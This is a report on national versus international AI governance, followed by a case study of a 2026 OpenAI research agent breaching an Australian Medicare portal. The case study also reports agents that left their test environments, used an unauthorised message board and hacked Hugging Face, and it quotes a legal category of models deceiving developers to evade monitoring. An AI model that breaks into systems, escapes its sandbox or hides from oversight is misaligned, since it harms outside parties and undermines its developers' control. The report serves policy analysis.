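# National values and binding international rules for powerful AI

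## The question and the theory of what to decide locally

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions through which governments, companies and international organisations shape how people build and use AI systems. Most AI law is national or regional. The European Union (EU) has one mandatory act for all its member states, while the United States has mostly preferred rules for particular sectors (Schiff, 2026, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*). China relies on both industry self-discipline and targeted legislation (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024, *Global AI governance*).

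These differences reflect disagreement about method and about values, such as what an AI system may say, whom it may watch and who should control it. Many governments therefore favour federated governance, in which each country makes its own rules within any limits that countries have agreed. Others call for global governance, in which an authority above the level of countries makes rules for everyone. The argument for common rules starts from spillovers. A spillover, which economists also call an externality, is a harm or benefit to people outside a country that results from that country's choice.

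The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and organisations, presents arguments for and against international coordination. Companies often build a system in one country and deploy it in others, where it may cause harm. Without coordination, firms can relocate to escape strict rules (regulatory arbitrage), and incompatible national standards can split markets. But coordination also constrains sovereignty, leaves less room for experiment, and can take years of negotiation among countries with different priorities. The report does not settle where the benefits of coordination outweigh these drawbacks. Developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024, and developers in China 24.2%, so most countries depend on models made elsewhere.

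Some spillovers occur through public opinion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a few prominent incidents anywhere can create enough unease to deprive everyone of a technology's benefits. Countries therefore share an interest in preventing accidents, but they can coordinate without identical regulation, provided they attend to the gaps that open when development, deployment and use cross borders (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). They might agree on a floor, which is a minimum that every country must meet and may exceed. A uniform rule is more demanding because no country may tighten or loosen it.

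### Where a rule can attach

Regulators can act on AI at four points: the chips, the training of a model, its release and its use.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government with such a company on its territory can affect developers abroad without anyone else's consent. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) lists export controls on these supply chokepoints among the ways one country's law changes conditions elsewhere.

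Rules on training often use a compute threshold, an amount of computation (counted in operations, or FLOP) above which extra duties apply to a model. This is convenient because developers can estimate how much computation training will use before they begin. However, a training threshold does not count the computation a model uses while it answers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer at that stage.

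At release, a developer decides who can access the model. It can keep the model on its own servers and offer access online, admit users in stages, or publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Publishing the parameters makes the model open-weight. With online access, the developer can later close an account or withdraw the model, but copies of an open-weight model stay on other people's machines, and no government can recall them all.

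Rules on use apply to what an employer, a hospital or a police force does with a system. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. That law mainly affects people who work or seek work in New York, while a decision to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen affects people everywhere. Some uses also cross borders, as when a fraudster aims a chatbot at victims abroad, but countries can more often make their own decisions about use than about release.

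### What makes a rule binding between countries

There is no world legislature, so a rule generally binds a country because that country has agreed to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the basic procedure for making treaties. Its preamble describes free consent and the duty to keep agreements (*pacta sunt servanda*) as universally recognised principles.

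States usually consent to a treaty in two steps. A government signs the text to show that it intends to join, and the state later ratifies it, in many countries only after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions in its text, typically a minimum number of ratifications. From then on, it binds only the states that have joined, which must carry it out in good faith and may not use domestic law to excuse a breach.

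A state can also join a treaty on narrower terms, or leave it. When it joins, it can make a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. The convention allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Withdrawal ends the state's duty, and many treaties set a notice period for it. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the other parties intended to allow that or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Negotiators sometimes write an opt-out into the common rules instead, so that all parties accept in advance a state's right to depart from the rules on stated grounds.

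A binding rule creates a legal duty for those who have accepted it, even if no one can enforce it. Roberts and colleagues trace the difficulty with such rules to the lack of a common government, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. A state cannot be sure whether anyone will enforce an agreement or what the other parties intend.

Without a common enforcer, treaties in different fields rely on different methods to secure compliance. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares three fields. Trade agreements exchange benefits, so a member harmed by a breach can bring a claim and withhold benefits in return. A government loses little directly when another mistreats its own citizens, so human rights treaties lack this means of enforcement and rely on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. Every party to a disarmament treaty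 has reason to worry about a single cheat, so these treaties depend on verification, in which outsiders check that a country or company does what it promised.

The differences seem to affect results. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance often fell short of their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms were the main thing negotiators could change to improve them. That does not prove that enforcement made the trade treaties work, because countries also comply with them to get what the other members offer.

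### The case for deciding locally

Governments can agree on a word and mean incompatible things by it. All members of the G20, a group of large economies, support "fairness" in AI. Roberts and colleagues compare how the principle was applied to facial recognition, where the EU's approach involved bans while China, citing social stability, permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. A global rule vague enough for both to sign would change nothing, and a precise one would impose one side's answer on the other side's population.

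Local choice also allows experiment, which has some value while nobody knows which AI rules work. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that current risk management practices are effective in the real world. When countries try different rules, each can learn from the others' results. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 1999) surveys this idea under the name "laboratory federalism". The analogy holds only if the effects of a failed experiment stay within the country that tried it. A country that tries a permissive rule on open-weight models also exposes its neighbours to the effects.

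Accountability is another argument for national regulation, because voters can dismiss a national government that regulates AI badly but not the secretariat of a treaty. Roberts and colleagues expect an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate, to run a higher risk of capture by industry than the IAEA itself, because large technology companies have commercial reasons to shape it. But national accountability is also incomplete, because the foreigners who bear a spillover do not vote in the country that causes it.

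A mistaken rule also does more damage the more widely it applies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-destroying chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and only a much later amendment began to phase them down. Cihon and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination between separate environmental treaties, but it is equally an example of a successful common rule spreading an error worldwide.

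The chance of such an error is high with AI. Schiff recalls that EU policymakers had worked intensively on AI for some years, yet most were surprised when generative AI became popular in late 2022. They could still amend their draft, but a treaty that a hundred countries had already ratified would have been much harder to change.

Some of the burden of local choice falls on companies. Faveri and colleagues describe firms that no longer know which of many overlapping frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check compliance. The researchers propose "regulatory interoperability", a deliberate overlap between national rules, such as when several countries write the same technical standard into their laws. That would ease the confusion but would not protect anyone from a country that prefers to have no rule.

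### Subsidiarity and the decentralisation theorem

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher level of government should act only where lower levels cannot do the job well enough. The EU's treaties contain a version of it, under which the Union may act outside its exclusive fields only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* gives the economic counterpart, that a service should be provided by the lowest level of government whose territory covers both its benefits and its costs.

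In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates formalised this intuition as the decentralisation theorem. It concerns public goods, which everyone in a jurisdiction receives in the same amount, such as clean air or a level of legal protection. Suppose that region *i* draws a net benefit W*ᵢ*(z) from an amount z of the good, and that only the amount in the region itself matters to it. A local government chooses the amount z*ᵢ* that maximises W*ᵢ*. A central government that must supply the same z everywhere can match that benefit in a given region but never exceed it, because W*ᵢ*(z*ᵢ*) ≥ W*ᵢ*(z) for every z. Summed over all regions, local choice therefore does at least as well as any uniform amount, and strictly better if the best amount differs between regions.

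The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) names two of them, that there are no spillovers and no economies of scale that would make central provision cheaper. The theorem also assumes that the centre can supply only a uniform amount. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, call uniformity within a jurisdiction not entirely realistic but a useful approximation. If the centre can treat regions differently, or set only a minimum, the theorem no longer settles whether decisions should be made locally.

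When costs and benefits cross borders, whether to decide locally depends on how large these spillovers are. Agrawal and colleagues report a model by Besley and Coate (2003) with two communities that have different average tastes. In this model, central provision is better when spillovers are strong, but local choice is better when they are weak, because the gain from fitting the good to each community then outweighs the loss from neglecting the neighbour. However, *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) shows that a larger spillover can sometimes narrow the difference between the two systems.

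This literature is about regions inside one country, and some of its remedies do not work between countries. A central government can correct a spillover with a matching grant, which pays a share of local spending and so encourages a town to provide more of the services that also benefit its neighbours. Countries have no common treasury to pay such grants. Economists also assume that residents can move to the community whose services suit them, but few people can do that between countries.

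The argument for a common minimum applies more readily to AI rules. *Tobin Meets Oates* examines a system in which the central government guarantees a minimum and local governments may add to it from their own resources. Over a relevant range of preferences, this system was more efficient than all the others compared. The paper's reason for a minimum was solidarity, meaning that people cared about what others received, but a minimum can also help with spillovers.

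### A floor against a uniform rule: an example

Suppose two countries each choose how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Country A prefers 2 and country B prefers 8. Each loses the square of the distance between the rule it lives under and the rule it prefers. Each also loses 5 × (10 − the other's strictness) because of the other's laxity.

| Arrangement | A's strictness | B's strictness | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
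|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice | 2 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Uniform rule of 5 | 5 | 5 | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 44 |

Under local choice, both countries have the rule they want, and B bears a spillover of 40 from A. The uniform rule somewhat reduces the harm to B, but it puts each country three steps from its preference, a loss of 9 for each. It also makes B relax its rule, which exposes A to more harm than before. The floor changes only A's rule, and B stays at its preferred level of 8, which also benefits A.

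The floor lowers the total but leaves A worse off by 9 and B better off by 15, so A will refuse it unless someone pays or presses A to accept. Any payment from B of more than 9 and less than 15 would leave both better off. B could instead make the floor a market access condition, a rule that outsiders must meet before they may sell or operate in its territory. How well that works depends on how much A's companies need B's customers.

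The ranking depends on the chosen numbers. Suppose a variable, *k*, replaces the 5 in the spillover. When *k* is zero, nothing crosses the border, so local choice costs nothing while the floor costs 9. This is Oates's case. The floor of 5 beats local choice only when *k* is above 3. When *k* is 5, local choice beats every uniform rule, the best of which, a strictness of 7.5, costs 55.5. When *k* is above 6, the best uniform rule beats local choice. The height of the floor also matters, because when *k* is 5, any floor above 7 costs more than local choice. The example assumes that B's extra strictness does not harm A. If it shut A's companies out of B's market, the floor would look less attractive.

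### The unilateralist's curse

In the example, each country knows what it is doing and follows its own interest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied a failure that can occur without selfishness. Each of several agents can take a step that affects them all, even if the others hold back. Everyone wants the common good and makes an honest but fallible estimate of what the step would do. If the step is in fact harmful, most will see that and hold back, but the most optimistic one goes ahead. In one of their hypothetical cases, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by spraying aerosols; nineteen decide against it and the twentieth sprays. They also cite a real case, in which Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting.

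The arithmetic is simple. Let each of *n* countries have a chance *p* of wrongly permitting something dangerous. A given country gets the decision right with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the countries err independently, all of them get it right with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so at least one of them errs with a chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5%, that is 23% for 5 countries and 64% for 20.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the step's true value plus a random error in each agent's estimate. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single agent misjudges it about 16% of the time, and with four agents the chance of a mistaken go-ahead is about one half.

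Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their information, demand more favourable evidence than they would if they were alone, or defer to a group decision. In theory, if five countries let a majority decide for all, the 23% risk falls to about 0.1%. National law can stop a reckless laboratory at home, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national laws recreates the problem between countries, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the step.

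Requiring everyone's agreement leads to the opposite error. If a worthwhile project needs the approval of 20 countries and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the project fails 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them. An AI treaty that required unanimity would have the same defect, because one member could keep a bad rule in place by declining to correct it.

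The assumption that errors are independent is the weak one. Governments read the same studies, listen to the same companies and copy one another's laws. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 5% however many countries there were, and a vote would not reduce it. When errors are correlated, the 64% is therefore too high, and voting offers less protection than it seems to.

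*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objects that agents may also correct for their own fallibility. The original paper already allows for this. In one version of its model, the best policy for each of four agents is to act only when its estimate exceeds zero by a full standard deviation. Governments may not reason this way. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have often been right, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards unilateral action did them good. Neither point offers much reassurance about irreversible steps.

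### The race to the bottom, and how efforts combine

Governments that compete for mobile business can end up in a race to the bottom without any of them making a mistake. Each has a reason to be slightly laxer than its neighbours, so all of them end up with laxer rules than they would have chosen together. Economists have studied this most closely in taxation. Jurisdictions keep taxes on capital low for fear that it will leave, and Agrawal and colleagues explain that they typically provide too few public goods as a result. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in AI between domestic capabilities and safety measures that could slow development, particularly where a country believes that others are not taking comparable measures.

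More research can correct an honest error, but it will not move a government that already understands the danger and fears losing its AI companies. Such a government needs to know that its rivals will keep the rule as well, which requires verification and some form of enforcement. Those who could supply these may not want to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites Simon Chesterman's observation that the actors with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

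The strength of the race is uncertain, because much of the case for it comes from models, and other models point the other way. Agrawal and colleagues report one by Ogawa and Wildasin (2009), which they regard as an exception. In it, capital causes pollution that drifts across borders, so a community that drives capital away with a higher tax suffers less pollution, which offsets the temptation to undercut. Strict rules in a large market can also spread because companies may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

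*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between safety and a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The result depends on whether a state thinks a catastrophe would be worse for it than losing to its rival. If it does, restraint can be in its own interest. Others argue that states should move fast now to have control later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that verification, thresholds and access controls all depend on regulation, which a deregulating state removes.

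How much one lax country matters depends on how different countries' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems where the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts from problems where it depends on the weakest participant. Climate change is the first kind. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, and a country that does nothing still benefits from what the others achieve, so each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Smallpox eradication was the second kind, since the disease could return from the last country where it circulated. Other countries therefore had good reason to help that country, and little reason to do more at home while it lagged.

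AI presents both kinds of problem. The electricity that data centres use adds up across countries. Preventing the publication of a dangerous open-weight model depends on the weakest participant, because one permissive country is enough for it to be published. Barrett also identifies problems that a single best effort can solve, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that safety research may be one of them. If one state finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and shares it, others are likely to adopt it.

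In the worked example, the spillover depended on each neighbour separately. Suppose instead that the laxest rule anywhere exposes both countries equally, so that each suffers 5 × (10 − the lower of the two levels of strictness). A's own laxity now harms A too, so it would raise its strictness from 2 to 4.5 unprompted. A floor of 5 would then leave it only 0.25 worse off. So countries that fear the same catastrophe should be easier to bring under a common floor than countries that only export harm to one another, as long as they agree that the danger is real.

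### One institution or many

Scholars have also argued for some years over who should look after the common part. Cihon and colleagues use the history of other treaties to compare a single central body with a patchwork of institutions. A central body has more authority. For example, the World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. A single forum is also cheaper to attend, which matters to poorer states.

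A central body is slow to build, though. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also concentrates lobbying in one place, and its failure could discredit later and better attempts.

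Cihon and colleagues also see a trade-off between breadth and depth, because a treaty that makes strict demands seldom attracts many members. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew anyway. Cihon and colleagues neither endorse nor reject a central body. They argue that one could be beneficial if it were well designed and covered a coherent set of issues, but could be worse than fragmentation if it were badly designed.

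Roberts and colleagues favor strengthening the existing institutions and improving coordination between them, and they think an IAEA for AI is not viable. They argue that AI does not pass through physical bottlenecks as nuclear materials do, and that states have not agreed on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons. They point to climate policy, where progress came from many levels of government and from companies after the attempt at one comprehensive deal failed in Copenhagen in 2009.

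Their argument is persuasive against a body that would govern all AI, from hiring software to weapons, but weaker against one limited to frontier models. The chip supply chain has chokepoints, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the key risks. The argument resumed in 2026, when people made new proposals for an international AI institution. Under one alternative, jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify only that a country regulates adequately, and the country would oversee companies and products.

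### Five questions to put to any arrangement

The theory cannot say how large a spillover is or whether a promise will hold. Existing arrangements, for AI and for older technologies, offer some evidence, and the same five questions can be put to each:

1. Where does the harm fall? If it stays within the country that makes the rule, the decentralisation theorem applies. If it crosses the border, it matters whether harms add up or one lax country is enough to cause them.
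2. What do countries decide in common? It may be a floor, a uniform rule, a shared procedure for assessing risk, or no more than a set of principles.
3. What does each country decide for itself, and does it do so by right, through an opt-out or a reservation, or only because nobody stops it?
4. What compels obedience? Candidates include courts, fines, inspection, exclusion from a market and the prospect of retaliation, as well as plain self-interest.
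5. What resulted? Signatures and ratifications are easy to count, but the test is whether governments and companies behaved differently, and whether the harm diminished.

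## An American AI agent in an Australian government system

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and using other software, without a person directing each step. Nobody had told this one to break into anything. The developer was in California and the website belonged to Australia, so the case shows what happens when one country's rules govern an activity and its effects reach another country.

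### The breach and the delay

The agent's target was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. It used an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that the agent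 accessed three other systems that month.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. In July a group of its agents left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) relays this account from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the July attacks led OpenAI to review its models' recent activity, and it has since notified dozens of third parties. The company had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August.

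On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

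| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from the 11th, Services Australia |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The central government as well |

The company and the government largely agree about what the agent accessed. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and written a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or left itself a way to regain access. The government also said that no personal information was involved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the material "not particularly sensitive" and said that it had since become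 public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed its officials on 22 September, so its reassurances relied at least partly on the company's account.

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the manner of the notice was unacceptable. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had learned of the breach only in August. That explains the first 54 days of the delay, but not the next 29. The company apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

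The government had also been slow. Its security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and the email took more than a week to reach the people who would decide how to respond. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate, but also concludes that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and did not suit this kind of event.

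### Whose rules governed the developer

Much of a country's power over foreign AI begins when a company releases a product and wants customers there. OpenAI had not released this model, which PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review describes as a non-public model on an internet research task. A rule about which AI products a company may sell in Australia would therefore not have applied to it. Only rules on what a developer does inside its own company would have applied, and those rules were American.

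The United States had no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. The closest law was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer violates the law.

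SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage)
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
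- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach does not seem to fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind requires no injury, but the agent got past a third party's defences, and nothing published about the case shows that it deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face incident comes closer, since those agents left their test environment and used a channel the company had not authorised. Whether it fits depends on whether that was deception and whether the test was designed to provoke it.

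If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to a Californian state office by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the federal government, but it does not require them or the company to tell a foreign government. Large developers must also send the same office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but these also leave out lesser harm abroad. No American law appears to have required OpenAI to inform Australia. The EU has its own reporting duty, but those reports go to European authorities.

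### What Australian law could do afterwards

Australia's computer offences cover conduct abroad that has its result in Australia, so distance did not prevent a prosecution. Proving intent was the harder problem. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence but called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent is not a legal person and cannot intend or know anything in law. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which is very difficult when the deployer neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both countries have joined, has the same gap because it requires its members to criminalise intentional access.

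Australia's existing reporting duties did not help either, because they fall on victims. Under a recent cyber security law, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million must report a ransom payment within 72 hours, according to IT Brief Australia. A company whose software breaks into someone else's system has no equivalent duty.

Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny relays. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law.

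The government has mostly responded with plans for new law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Developers might have to report incidents to the government quickly, keep security controls in place throughout development and allow independent evaluation of their models. The review also suggested protections for companies that disclose near misses, modelled on existing limits on how officials may use information they receive from a hacked business. Officials will study a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would avoid the problem Hattie described, because a prosecutor would have to examine the company's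 precautions but would not need to prove what anyone intended.

Such a law can bind OpenAI in practice because OpenAI wants to keep doing business in Australia. But Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts any fine could be large enough to matter to companies this rich, and wants their executives to be criminally liable. The review recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and safety work in Australia "in order to maximise leverage" with them. A country with a smaller market and no such work would have much less leverage, although an agent could enter its systems just as easily.

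### The duties of the developer's home state

International law has a rule for harm that crosses a border, which began with a case about a private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter damaged crops and forests in the American state of Washington. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide the dispute, and in 1941 it held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay compensation, and the tribunal set operating rules for the smelter.

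The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, because a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. Albania did not settle Britain's compensation claim until the 1990s.

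Under the resulting standard, which lawyers call due diligence, a state must take the reasonable measures available to it when it knows, or ought to know, of a serious risk, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will leave its territory. This duty matters because a private company's act is not normally an act of the state. A state is responsible for the acts of its own officials, bodies to which it has given public powers, and people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can also become responsible by adopting someone else's conduct as its own. None of these grounds applies to OpenAI's research task, so Australia could complain only that the United States had failed to supervise the company.

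On the known facts, that complaint would probably fail. OpenAI had not recorded the breach before August, and nothing published suggests that the US government knew earlier. The harm was also slight, while the *Trail Smelter* tribunal required serious consequences. Whether the duty applies to computer networks is also disputed. United Nations members have endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but they described it as voluntary, and Britain and Israel have questioned whether it is yet binding under customary international law. In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that would require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance and warn its neighbours of emergencies without delay. Those articles never became a treaty and cover only harm with physical consequences.

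A later case could have a different outcome. The United States now knows that agents in American laboratories have entered other people's systems more than once. The PM&C review predicts more such incidents and mentions comparable ones outside Australia that OpenAI and another American developer, Anthropic, have since disclosed. If a similar agent damaged a foreign hospital's systems next year, the American government could hardly say that nobody had foreseen the risk. Australia would still have trouble getting a ruling, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and would usually have to consent to the case.

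### Accidents, misuse and pressure on rivals

A country that regulates AI lightly can affect others in three ways, which need different remedies. First, its AI systems could cause accidental harm. Each poorly supervised laboratory adds to that risk, so stricter supervision in one country helps everyone even if others do nothing. Second, people could misuse what the country allows its companies to release, and the most permissive country can undo the caution of the rest. Third, light regulation can pressure rivals to hurry, and the harm may then come from a laboratory in a country that would have preferred to be careful.

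The Medicare breach was an accident. It does not prove that lax American law was to blame, since a stricter law might also have failed to prevent it. Walsh argues that OpenAI could have avoided such hacks by disconnecting the machine from the internet. That is true, but the agent's task was web research, which it could not have done offline. A legal duty to monitor agents as they work is more realistic, and might have led to the breach being caught within hours.

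There was no misuse, because OpenAI had not released the model and no outsider was directing it. There is also little evidence of pressure on rivals. The PM&C review mentions market incentives to develop more capable systems quickly, but it does not say that American permissiveness made anyone else less careful. Australia responded to the breach by planning stricter rules, but it has no frontier developer to lose, so its response is weak evidence of how a country competing to build frontier AI would behave. If Australia's plan to attract American laboratories succeeds, it may also have a reason to regulate them less strictly.

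### Whether a duty to notify would be enough

A sceptic can fairly argue that the incident calls for only a small response. An agent read some dull files on a statistics portal, and the main complaint was that Australia heard about it late. On this view, countries need a duty to notify one another of such incidents, but a global regulator would be disproportionate. The American government has a similar view of international institutions. At a United Nations Security Council meeting on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue on AI drift towards global governance.

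The sceptic's proposal has a good precedent. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident only five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. It requires a state to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread significant radioactivity across borders, but lets each country regulate its own reactors, so a state gives up little by accepting it. The United States has already agreed to a limited arrangement with China on AI incidents, so it does not object to every form of notification.

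However, a duty to notify would have removed only part of the delay in this case. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The portal would still have been open to the same attack for the 54 days before that, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed. It found the breach during a review it began after a different incident, and no law had required it to look. A useful duty to notify must therefore include a duty to monitor, and regulators would need access to the laboratory to check that the monitoring works. This makes the sceptic's proposal closer to safety regulation than it first appears, although a national authority could still do the checking.

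It would also need some common rules. If every country wrote its own version, a developer whose agent had touched systems in 40 countries might owe 40 reports with different deadlines and definitions, and would be tempted to prepare only the reports for large markets carefully. A shared definition of an incident, a common deadline and a list of official contact points would avoid that. OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half in a mailbox for tips from the public. A contact list would have prevented that delay at almost no cost. Australia is already working with others on common standards for reporting safety incidents, according to PM&C's terms of reference. Home states would then have to write the duty into their own law, since they can penalise a developer that has no business in the country it harmed.

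The harder objection concerns severity. Albanese called the direct effects minor but warned that the same kind of incident could be more serious elsewhere. The agent was looking for spending figures, which were behind what Marles described as a fence that was not particularly high. The stakes were low because of the task and the target, not because of any safeguard. Still, one harmless breach is poor evidence of how likely a disastrous one is, and it would be a mistake to create a global regulator because of it. Notification works well when the victim can still close the hole, restore the data or warn the people affected. It helps much less when the harm is complete before anyone sends the email, and preventing that kind of harm requires a rule that applies before the agent starts work.

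## National rules on what AI may say and show

Governments have more control over a chatbot that a company offers to their citizens than Australia had over OpenAI's unreleased agent. They also have more reason to want different rules, since countries disagree far more about nudity, religion and political criticism than about hacking.

### The Grok images

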